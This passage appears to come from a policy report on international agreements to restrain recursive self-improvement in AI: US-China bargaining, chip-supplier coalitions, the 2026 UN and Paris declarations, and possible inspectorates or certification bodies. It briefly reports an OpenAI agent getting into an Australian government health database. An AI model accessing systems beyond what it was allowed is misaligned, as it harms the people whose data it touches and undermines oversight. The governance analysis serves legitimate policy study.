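The United States has also organised its partners' supply chains without China. Its Pax Silica declaration, launched in December 2025 with countries including Japan, South Korea and Australia, promotes cooperation on minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. China objects to groupings like this as exclusive blocs. The most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines that make them from the Netherlands, so the United States and China couldn't control supply by themselves. A deal between them on RSI would therefore need a similar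 coalition, but Pax Silica currently aims to reduce dependence on China, which would have to be a partner in the deal.

### Distrust and changes of leader

Each government tends to see the other's proposals as tactical. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. In Washington, Kratsios wrote a memo alleging "industrial-scale" theft of US companies' most advanced AI by groups in China, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported in May. The accusation matters for verification because inspectors who confirm that a laboratory has stopped may also learn how its models work. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject any scheme that relies on voluntary declarations.

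Countries have signed nuclear treaties despite distrusting each other, and they use inspections because of that distrust. A leader suddenly abandoning an agreement is harder to guard against. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after Obama agreed to it, although inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Senate approval would not have protected the deal much, since presidents have also withdrawn from ratified treaties on their own authority, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, and at the current pace, the length of tasks AI can handle would roughly triple in that time.

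Jack Clark thinks an AI model will probably have trained its own successor by the end of 2028, and the next American president takes office weeks later, in January 2029. An agreement that depended on Trump's relationship with Xi might therefore lapse around the time it was most needed. China has no fixed date for replacing its leader, but he can also change course, and because the country has no free press or opposition, the rest of the world might learn of it late.

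### How a two-state deal does on the five tests

*Consequences for breach* can be stronger between these two states than between companies, because the states have much more to withhold from each other. The AI dialogue began inside trade talks, and the Shenzhen meeting covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions, according to BigGo Finance. Trade penalties are more credible than a threat to restart a race that both sides fear, but they may still be too small. Suppose a breakout were worth $1 trillion, less than investors thought Anthropic was worth in September, and getting caught cost the cheater $60 billion. Deterrence would then require a 94% chance of detection. Tying AI to trade also means that a dispute over soybeans could end the limit on RSI.

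*Verifiability* depends partly on whether anyone can check compute limits across borders. Having only two parties helps because each gets the same access it gives, and fewer foreigners see its secrets. But if the United States and China disagreed about whether a developer had crossed a threshold, as METR and Anthropic did, a council of two would be deadlocked with nobody to break the tie, much as the INF parties were after 2014.

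START is an encouraging precedent for *durability*, while the moratorium is a cautionary one. The September texts are more like the moratorium because they have no definitions, inspections or procedure for tightening the terms, and either side could abandon them without breaking a rule.

A two-state deal has a legitimacy problem, because most of the people at risk live in neither country. Diao Daming of Renmin University told Chinese state radio that the two powers could provide "dual-engine" leadership for global AI governance. Other governments may see a duopoly that keeps the best technology for itself and forbids everyone else to catch up. China has been careful to avoid that impression, and in July it announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. It would lose some of the goodwill from those partnerships if a deal excluded these countries.

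The *coverage* of an agreement depends first on whether each government can bind its own developers. Beijing can order its companies to stop, but Washington has so far asked American developers only for a "morally binding" promise that leaves out RSI. A president who offered China a 90-day wait between models would need Congress, or some untested use of existing powers, to impose it. Open models are another gap, and Beijing has reasons to keep it because, as Roytburg notes, it is using open-source AI to win friends abroad. Anyone who has downloaded a strong model can keep working on it after both governments have stopped, so developers in third countries could reach the frontier sooner than the couple of years Scher and colleagues expect. Unless those countries stopped too, a US-Chinese halt would probably last no longer than it took them to catch up, even if both sides kept it perfectly.

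## What would a wider group of countries add?

Adding more countries could make a US-Chinese halt last longer and would bring in the states that make the hardware. Supporters of a multilateral agreement also argue that it can survive one leader's change of mind, and that the people who bear the risk should have a say. In the autumn of 2026, several groups of governments put their views on frontier AI in writing, so we can check how much of such an agreement they are ready for.

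### How much danger would remain outside a two-state deal?

Suppose ten developers stay outside an agreement that draws the line at full RSI, and each has a 5% chance of crossing that line in a given period. The chance that none crosses it is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one does. Over three periods, that chance rises to 79%.

This arithmetic treats the ten as equally capable and independent, and they would be neither. Because their capabilities differ, which developers join matters much more than how many. If one outsider had a 30% chance and the other nine had 1% each, the combined chance would be 36%. Signing up all nine weak developers would only lower it to 30%, while signing up just the strong one would lower it to below 9%.

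Assuming independence probably overstates the danger. Outsiders would work from the same downloaded models and published methods, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where either all ten succeed or none does, the chance that any succeeds falls back to 5%. But a deal that restricts research in two countries creates an incentive to move some of their chips, money and researchers elsewhere, which could raise the 5% itself.

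Whether ten is realistic depends on the cost of getting near the line. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in the MIRI draft, takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second. At a rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, that comes to about $700,000, which thousands of companies and universities could afford. But with today's methods, a model trained with that much compute would be far from full RSI. A run of 10^27 FLOP, closer to the frontier, would cost about $700 million on the same assumptions, before salaries and failed experiments. Perhaps a few dozen organisations outside the United States and China could raise that much money, and few of them have the researchers to spend it well.

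Outsiders could, however, start from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. By late 2026 the best of these trail the best closed models by only some months. If the lag is six months and the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a downloaded model can handle tasks about a third as long as the leaders' models can. A developer could skip most of the training cost and spend its money on running such a model as a researcher. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a halt that bound Chinese developers would also cut off the supply of new ones, and outsiders would have to start from increasingly dated models.

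Outsiders would still gain from better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the $700 million run would cost about $9 million after four years. During a pause of a year or so, there would realistically be two or three outsiders with a small chance each, so a two-state deal might well be enough. For the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind, ten outsiders seems too low. People who disagree about whether third countries matter may actually disagree about how long the restraint has to last.

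### The countries that make and house the chips

A handful of states could make it much harder for anyone outside an agreement to build advanced AI. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It prints their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. ASML gets its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, most of it from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and tools that chip factories use. Data centres are more spread out, with large projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and elsewhere.

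If these states joined an agreement, they could enforce two kinds of rule. Exporters could register every chip and refuse to sell to countries outside the deal. Host governments could send inspectors into data centres on their territory, which no foreign power can do without permission. If the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year, chips not yet sold will make up half of the stock in one year and three quarters in two, so conditions on new sales would soon cover most of the world's compute. Those conditions would not affect chips already in use, China's own production, or research that needs little compute.

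These countries would probably enforce a rule better if they had helped to write it. Washington can pressure them without making them members, as it did in 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan tightened their own controls on chipmaking equipment. But a government that gives up sales for another country's policy will look for exceptions. Controlling the supply chain requires only about ten members, so this is an argument for a plurilateral agreement and gives no reason to include the other 180 or so states.

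Taiwan is the difficult case because it isn't a UN member and Beijing would refuse to let it sign as a state. But the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept inspecting Taiwan's reactors since Taiwan lost its seat there in the early 1970s, under an arrangement that involves the United States. A similar arrangement for chip factories seems possible if Beijing tolerates it.

### A say for those who bear the risk

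Another argument for a wider group is legitimacy, since frontier AI can affect countries that host none of its developers. On September 23, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia hosts no frontier developer, and neither an accord between American companies nor a treaty between Washington and Beijing would have entitled it to an explanation, let alone a vote on whether the work should continue.

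On the same day, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". In his speech (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*), he also rejected the companies' claim that a race keeps them from slowing down, but added that nobody should count on them to slow down. Sam Altman largely agreed about who should decide, telling the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

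An American official could reply that US voters never agreed to let other governments decide how fast American companies may work. That is a reasonable objection to giving every state a veto, but a weaker one to giving states a say in the limits and a right to know about accidents, because voters in other countries never agreed to the risk either.

A wider agreement would be more legitimate than a deal between two governments, but many governments can sign and still represent only a small share of the world's people. The 20 countries on the first list of signatories to the autumn's most prominent declaration have about 490 million people, or 6% of the world's population. A wider agreement would need India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria before its members could claim to represent most of the people at risk.

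### What governments signed in the autumn of 2026

Five interventions between mid-September and early November show how far this has gone.

| | Who backed it | Who didn't | Binding | RSI named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter from Volker Türk, September 14 | The UN human rights chief, writing alone | Not open for signature | No | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 21 | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the European Commission (first list) | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | No | No |
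| Security Council meeting, September 23 | A briefing, with nothing to sign | The US and Russia argued against global rules | No | No limit proposed |
| Civil society statement, September 24 | 22 organisations and 9 individuals by September 28 | No government or frontier developer | No | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 9 | Six to nine states and nine or ten companies, depending on the copy | US, China, Google, Meta | No | No |

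The only statements that mention recursive self-improvement by name come from signatories who have no power to limit it. On September 7, Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later he addressed an open letter to both states and developers (AFP, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026). He wanted the states that host frontier companies to require reports of serious incidents and to verify what the companies' models can do. He wrote that no company should decide by itself "which risks the world must accept" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026).

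That report, from the UN's own news service, leaves out Türk's most specific request. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026) describes it as a call for countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately, until researchers work out how to make it safe. Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, which wants the same thing, but the civil society groups also say Türk asked companies to limit RSI.

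Those groups made the most precise proposal of the season in CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They wrote that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and that governments should use those limits as the starting point for one common threshold, verified by independent assessors. An authority with enforcement powers would require developers to show that their models are safe, including models used only in-house. Auditors would choose the scope of their own tests and be free to publish the results. This would fix much of what was wrong with the White House Accord, but it is only a request, and the same groups know that such requests can go unmet. In September 2025 a Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month to go, none of the statements in the table sets a red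 line.

Governments came closest to restraint in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories include Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. They want mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. A measured level of automated AI research could be such a threshold, but the signatories didn't specify any.

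Even the number of signatories is uncertain. The Finnish list has 20 countries and 22 names, including two Finns and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, gives 22, which matches the number of names on the Finnish list. The civil society groups wrote of more than 27 heads of state and government. The call stayed open for endorsement, so each count may have been correct when it was made.

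### Does a broader text have to be a weaker one?

Critics of multilateral diplomacy say that every extra signatory weakens the text. The Paris Call is a fair test of this claim because it brought in France and several leading companies that had not signed the September call, and its wording was softer. The leaders in September asked for mandatory testing, while developers in Paris promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Paris Call also dropped the proposed institution and the thresholds. Its signatories instead agreed on the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

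The later text is stronger in one respect, because developers committed to build mechanisms that can shut down their models "including during training and internal use", which is where RSI would happen. Neither the September call nor the White House Accord is as specific about this. But nobody agreed on when to use these mechanisms, and the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign.

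Official copies of the Paris Call list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the statement is open to new endorsements, which probably explains the added states, but Sakana's absence is harder to explain.

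The copies also differ in substance. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the areas where the signatories urgently want tangible results. The Canadian copy has the same sentence without that word. Ottawa seems to have published about an hour before Paris, so the word could be a late addition, but the Canadian page still lacked it after an update that evening. The discrepancy may be a clerical slip. No copy explains how verification would work, so the discrepancy has no practical effect for now, but it would be a serious problem in a treaty.

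A weak first agreement can lead to binding limits later. The 1985 Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer didn't limit any chemicals, but two years later governments added limits in the Montreal Protocol, which they then tightened repeatedly. The 1992 climate convention also started without binding cuts, and more than thirty years later global emissions are much higher. Ozone diplomacy went faster partly because a few companies made most of the chemicals and had substitutes to sell. Recursive self-improvement also involves only a few producers, but it has no obvious substitute.

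### Vetoes and slow treaties

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every state, and its September meeting was its first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired it and compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were admitting that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). China's ambassador called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight.

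Michael Kratsios answered for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global governance structure. Russia's delegate wanted each state to set its own controls and any dialogue between governments to rest on consensus (Xinhua's Chinese-language report). Either country can veto a binding resolution. The American position predates the summer's accidents, and the Hugging Face attack doesn't seem to have changed it. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records that Kratsios told the Council in 2025 that his government totally rejected international efforts at centralized control.

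States can get around a veto by negotiating elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Within a week its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Canada and its partners negotiated the ban on anti-personnel mines outside the usual forums, and 122 states signed it in December 1997, 14 months after the process began. But such a treaty binds only the states that join it, so countries that would have vetoed it can still stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with the mine treaty.

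How long a treaty takes to negotiate depends on what it has to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention, with its elaborate inspections, took more than a decade. But after Chernobyl in April 1986, governments agreed by September on a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents, and it was in force by the end of October. AI agreements could follow the same pattern. Bengio and Altman asked the Council for common systems to report AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), and the Paris signatories want governments and companies to classify incidents in the same way. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

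Agreements like these are achievable within months and worth having, but they wouldn't restrain RSI, because incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. If full RSI is a year or two away, a broad treaty with limits and inspections would come too late, and the leading states would have to act first and let others join.

### Can it work without the United States and China?

The most serious objection to everything governments signed in 2026 is that the United States and China are missing from it. In early 2025, they held about 90% of known AI supercomputer performance, so all other countries together could directly govern about a tenth of it.

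Of the states in the hardware supply chain, the Netherlands signed both declarations, Germany and the United Arab Emirates are on the first list for the September call, and Japan is on the Dutch list for the Paris one. Taiwan and South Korea are on none of these lists. A coalition of suppliers could in principle stop selling to American developers until they accepted limits, but most of these countries depend on the United States for their security, so it is very hard to imagine them trying.

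Access to markets is a more plausible lever. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to halt the development of RSI and shut out AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. A joint ban by the European Union, Canada, Japan and Australia would cost American companies a lot of revenue. But those countries would lose access to the best models, and a company close to full RSI might accept losing some customers for a year. This lever probably works better for getting evaluators inside companies than for stopping their most valuable research.

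A group without the leaders could also prepare an agreement for them to join. Its members could negotiate definitions and procedures now, and provide that the limits take effect only when both the United States and China have ratified, so that nobody would be holding back alone. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires too many ratifications. It enters into force only after 44 named states ratify it, and after thirty years it is still not in force because nine of them currently have not. A treaty on RSI would need to name far fewer. Even so, between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon, so the effort to ban tests may have strengthened a norm against testing even though the treaty never took effect. A worldwide network of sensors that would have detected most tests also helped support the norm.

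Britain has the next chance to bring the United States and China into the same talks, since both belong to the G20 and Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. Miliband promised to make AI central to the discussions and seek a single set of global standards, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global agreement. But the G20 works by consensus, so Washington could block anything it disliked there too.

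### If one leader walks out

A bilateral treaty ends when one party leaves, while a multilateral one continues for the other members, and the country that left can rejoin later. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021, after a new president sent a short letter. It left again in January 2026. Rebuilding a bilateral deal would have taken a new negotiation after each exit.

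How much a wider group protects an agreement against withdrawal depends on which country leaves. After Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, all the other parties stayed in, including China, Russia and three European powers. But American sanctions deterred the companies whose business was Iran's reward for complying, and Iran began breaking the deal's limits a year later. If a future president took the United States out of an agreement on RSI, the institution and its inspectors could remain but the restraint could collapse, because China would be unlikely to hold back while American companies went ahead.

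Smaller members can leave as well. Estonia, Finland and Latvia, which all signed the Call for Control, have withdrawn from the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. They had given up mines for a generation, and RSI could matter far more to a country's security than that fairly minor weapon.

A wider agreement therefore makes it easier to recover from a bad decision by one of the leading powers, but it can't make up for the harm while the decision stands. It seems more useful against a gradual loss of interest, because a government that wants to relax the rules quietly has to persuade many partners instead of one, and some of those partners have no developers who would profit.

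### Starting small, and what later members would want

Most of this points towards a small group that is designed to grow. In 1975 seven nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on terms for their sales, and the group now has 48 members. The Montreal Protocol began with 24 countries and the European Community. Its members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which gave those countries a reason to join. In 1990 the members also agreed on a fund to help poorer countries adapt, with up to $240 million for its first three years. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every UN member joined.

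For RSI, a first group of ten to fifteen states could include the United States and China, the main hardware suppliers, the largest hosts of data centres, and countries such as France and Canada whose developers might otherwise catch up. That would cover nearly everyone with a realistic chance of reaching RSI in the next few years. Chips and access to strong models could serve the same purpose as trade restrictions and the fund did for ozone.

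Countries outside a club of this kind would recognize the arrangement from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India never joined that treaty because it allowed five states to keep their nuclear weapons and forbade everyone else to acquire them. A cap on training compute like MIRI's would have a similar effect, because countries that hadn't built a large model before the cap took effect would depend on those that had.

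Developing countries often raised this worry in 2026. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's opening debate, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Equitable access was one of the main themes. The leaders who signed the Call for Control, including those of Kenya and South Africa, wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. Kratsios made a competing offer at the Security Council, telling allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in those benefits. A government that can get American models without signing an agreement has little reason to accept limits unless the agreement offers it at least as much.

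Open-weight models make the bargain harder. They are often the only strong models that a university or a small company in a poor country can afford to adapt, but they could also help an outsider catch up with those who have halted. The Paris signatories acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from downloaded models and wanted to preserve the benefits of open development for research and innovation, but they did not decide when one concern should outweigh the other.

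How many countries would join depends heavily on what the agreement limits. Few governments plan to let AI systems train their own successors unsupervised, so most would give up very little by accepting a narrow ban on that. A compute cap would take away their option of ever building a large model of their own. It would therefore be much easier to persuade a wide group of countries to accept the ban, but inspectors would probably find the cap much easier to check.

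## Which institutions could carry a collective agreement?

Whether an agreement on RSI bans unsupervised self-improvement or caps training compute, somebody has to set and revise thresholds, verify compliance, convene governments when a model crosses a threshold, and respond to breaches. In a call published by the President of the Republic of Finland in September, leaders urged UN members to explore an institution for the first three jobs. They left out responding to breaches, perhaps because governments are more willing to let an international body measure things than to let it punish them.

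Several bodies could share this work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions, from safety research to controlling chips and other inputs, and groups them into four types of institution. A commission would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. A governance organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A "collaborative" would give underserved countries access to advanced AI, and a safety project would give leading researchers compute and models to work on reducing risks.

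Only the governance organisation could administer a limit on RSI. Monitoring matters most for such a limit, and it is the part Ho and colleagues were least confident about. They thought adequate monitoring would be highly difficult "across major geopolitical divides", where a deal on RSI would need it. They also noted that setting international standards tends to be slow. A small club of like-minded countries can decide faster, but may find it harder to enlist others later.

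### Six forms an agreement could take

| Form | Main power | Members | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with protocols | Adds limits over time | Open to all states | Consensus, or a large majority if the text allows it |
| Inspectorate | Inspects sites and reports breaches | All parties, with an elected board | Usually a majority of the board |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Judges national regulators, and members restrict trade with those that fail | A core group that grows | Undecided: weighted votes, permanent seats or consensus |
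| Parallel national laws | Each state enforces its own law | Any state that legislates | No joint decisions |
| Joint laboratory | Builds and holds advanced models | States that pay for it | Votes of the member states |
| Chip suppliers' club | Refuses exports | About ten states | Consensus, with each state licensing its own exports |

A *framework convention* sets out an aim and a schedule of meetings, and leaves the limits to later protocols. How well it works depends a lot on the voting rule. The parties to the 1992 climate convention never agreed on a voting rule, so they have decided by consensus since their first conference in 1995. This lets a few countries hold up the rest. Under the Montreal Protocol, two thirds of the parties can tighten the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers, if they include a majority of the richer countries and a majority of the poorer ones. The new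 limit binds all parties about six months later, without further ratification.

Even six months is a long time in AI, so a protocol on RSI would probably have to let experts adjust thresholds between meetings. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement describes a technical body that could do this.

An inspectorate could be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its 35-member board can report a violator to the UN Security Council. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the comparison holds because training a frontier model takes scarce, expensive hardware in a few places, so inspectors could detect and count that hardware much as they do nuclear material. This is a good argument for limits on very large training runs, but a weaker one for a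 ban on automated research, which developers can do on chips they already own for other reasons.

*Certification* relies less on foreign inspectors. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had adopted the common standards in law and could reliably enforce them. In one version, national regulators would license models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Because these regulators would deal with the companies directly, foreign officials would have less opportunity to learn trade secrets.

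The proposal relies on trade restrictions for enforcement. Members would refuse to import AI products whose supply chains include an uncertified country, or to export chips and models to one. In a stricter version, a country would have to write those restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Governments usually have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each hopes another will do it. Here the penalty would apply automatically unless governments acted together to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues concede that if one major market left, the others could drop the stricter rules too.

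Trager and colleagues took their model from aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses countries' controls on money laundering and puts those with weak controls on a grey or black list. Kida and Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. But the FATF has never listed the United States, even though its 2016 review found that American rules on disclosing who owns companies were non-compliant. A certifier of AI regulators would face the same temptation to be lenient with powerful countries, which are the ones an RSI agreement needs to restrain.

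The plan also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues expected military arms control to be slower and harder, and wanted to start where progress was likely. That was reasonable in 2023, when they expected serious risks to arise first in the private sector. But if a government moved automated AI research into a defence programme, its certificate would not cover that research.

*Parallel national laws* need no treaty if countries copy one another's thresholds, but so far they have copied the topics instead. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all twenty address the same four functions in similar terms. But of the 17 that define which general-purpose models they cover, 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces, and only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold.

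The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whereas the Korean threshold is 10^26, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed only the EU's threshold. The EU's AI Act comes unusually close to naming recursive self-improvement, because its preamble lists models "training other models" among the risks to consider. A shared threshold for automated research could build on that wording, but parallel laws have no common body to judge compliance, and any parliament can repeal its own law.

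A *joint laboratory* would do the dangerous research in one place on behalf of many countries. The usual models are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote, and ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France. ITER shows that rivals can share a project, since the United States, China and Russia all belong. It also shows that shared projects can be slow. The members signed the agreement in 2006 and planned to start the machine in 2016, but in 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034.

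Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the pros and cons of a joint project and the version its author thinks best. A single project would remove the race between its members. But several plans exempt the joint laboratory from the limits they put on everyone else, which undermines the case for those limits. If the limits exist because nobody knows how to build a safe successor, an international team doesn't know either. The exemption makes more sense if the main worry is haste, since a laboratory without competitors could stop without being overtaken.

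A *suppliers' club* is the quickest to set up. Exporters of nuclear, missile, chemical and conventional military technology already run four. Members tell each other about sales they have refused, and under a "no undercut" policy they don't make a sale that another member has turned down. Including a rival can make it harder to agree on new controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the club for conventional arms and dual-use goods, works by consensus and includes Russia, so since the invasion of Ukraine other members have introduced some new controls nationally rather than through the club. A chip club could avoid this problem by leaving China out, but it would then be enforcing rules on China without China's participation.

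These forms can be combined. A suppliers' club could begin within months, while certification needs competent national regulators and an inspectorate needs countries to admit foreign inspectors. For the first year or two of restraint, a suppliers' club with a small technical body seems the most realistic combination.

### The bodies that exist in late 2026

The UN has a scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Its job is to summarise existing research once a year without prescribing policy. Its summaries could help governments agree on what automated research looks like. But companies hold the best evidence on RSI, and the panel has no power to demand it. METR had far better access to Anthropic than the panel is likely to get, and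 still could not publish much of what it saw.

The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments, companies and civil society can exchange views there, but the dialogue can't adopt binding rules.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has more of the necessary skills. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The Paris declaration published by the Government of the Netherlands gives it a modest role in making evaluation methods and results easier to compare. The network could plausibly develop a common test for automated research but can't require anyone to take it.

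China is not a member of the network. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposed that Trump and Xi sign a treaty restricting AI only when models came close to causing global threats. The network would decide when models had reached that point. The article also called for including China, which would otherwise have no reason to accept the network's decision.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has the only broad international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed. But the treaty does not cover national defence, and it exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer using an unreleased model to build the next one would mostly fall within the research exemption.

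The newest body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is Chinese. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Kazakhstan has signed both this agreement and the Call for Control, so the two groups are not entirely separate.

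China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation for international cooperation and global governance, which should keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". The ministry's summary mentions no limits, inspections or penalties. Access to technology is a large part of WAICO's appeal. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists it among the organisation's objectives. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

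WAICO sits outside the UN system, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A body with China but without the United States could prepare standards for its own side, as could a network with the United States but without China, but somebody would then have to reconcile the two sets.

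None of these bodies has a mandate to limit RSI or to convene governments when a model crosses a threshold. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, suggests holding a convention at that point. Countries that had verifiably paused development could send delegates to draft treaties on AI limits and on other problems of an "intelligence explosion", such as who may claim resources in space. This gives a leading country a reason to pause, because otherwise others would write the rules without it. But a country confident of winning the race may not care much about those rules, and someone would have to verify the pauses before the convention could start.

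### Four treaties and how far they compare

| Treaty | In force | Who checks compliance | A serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 | IAEA inspectors | North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Nobody | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol | 1989 | Countries report their own figures, and scientists measure the air | Factories in China made a banned chemical after 2012 |
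| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Inspectors from its own organisation | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |

The NPT has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections have also improved since Iraq hid a weapons programme from the IAEA until the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was able to do so partly because inspectors mostly checked material that governments had declared. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared work in countries that accept it.

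An AI agreement would have to restrain different countries from those the NPT restrains. NPT inspections mainly restrain countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their own sites to offer for inspection. An agreement on RSI would have to put its tightest limits on the countries with the most advanced technology, and they would have the most secrets to lose. There are suspicions that some countries used the IAEA to learn nuclear technology. The five nuclear powers also share an interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small. Trager and colleagues think this shared interest makes the IAEA much easier to govern than an AI agency would be, since the great powers' interests in AI diverge.

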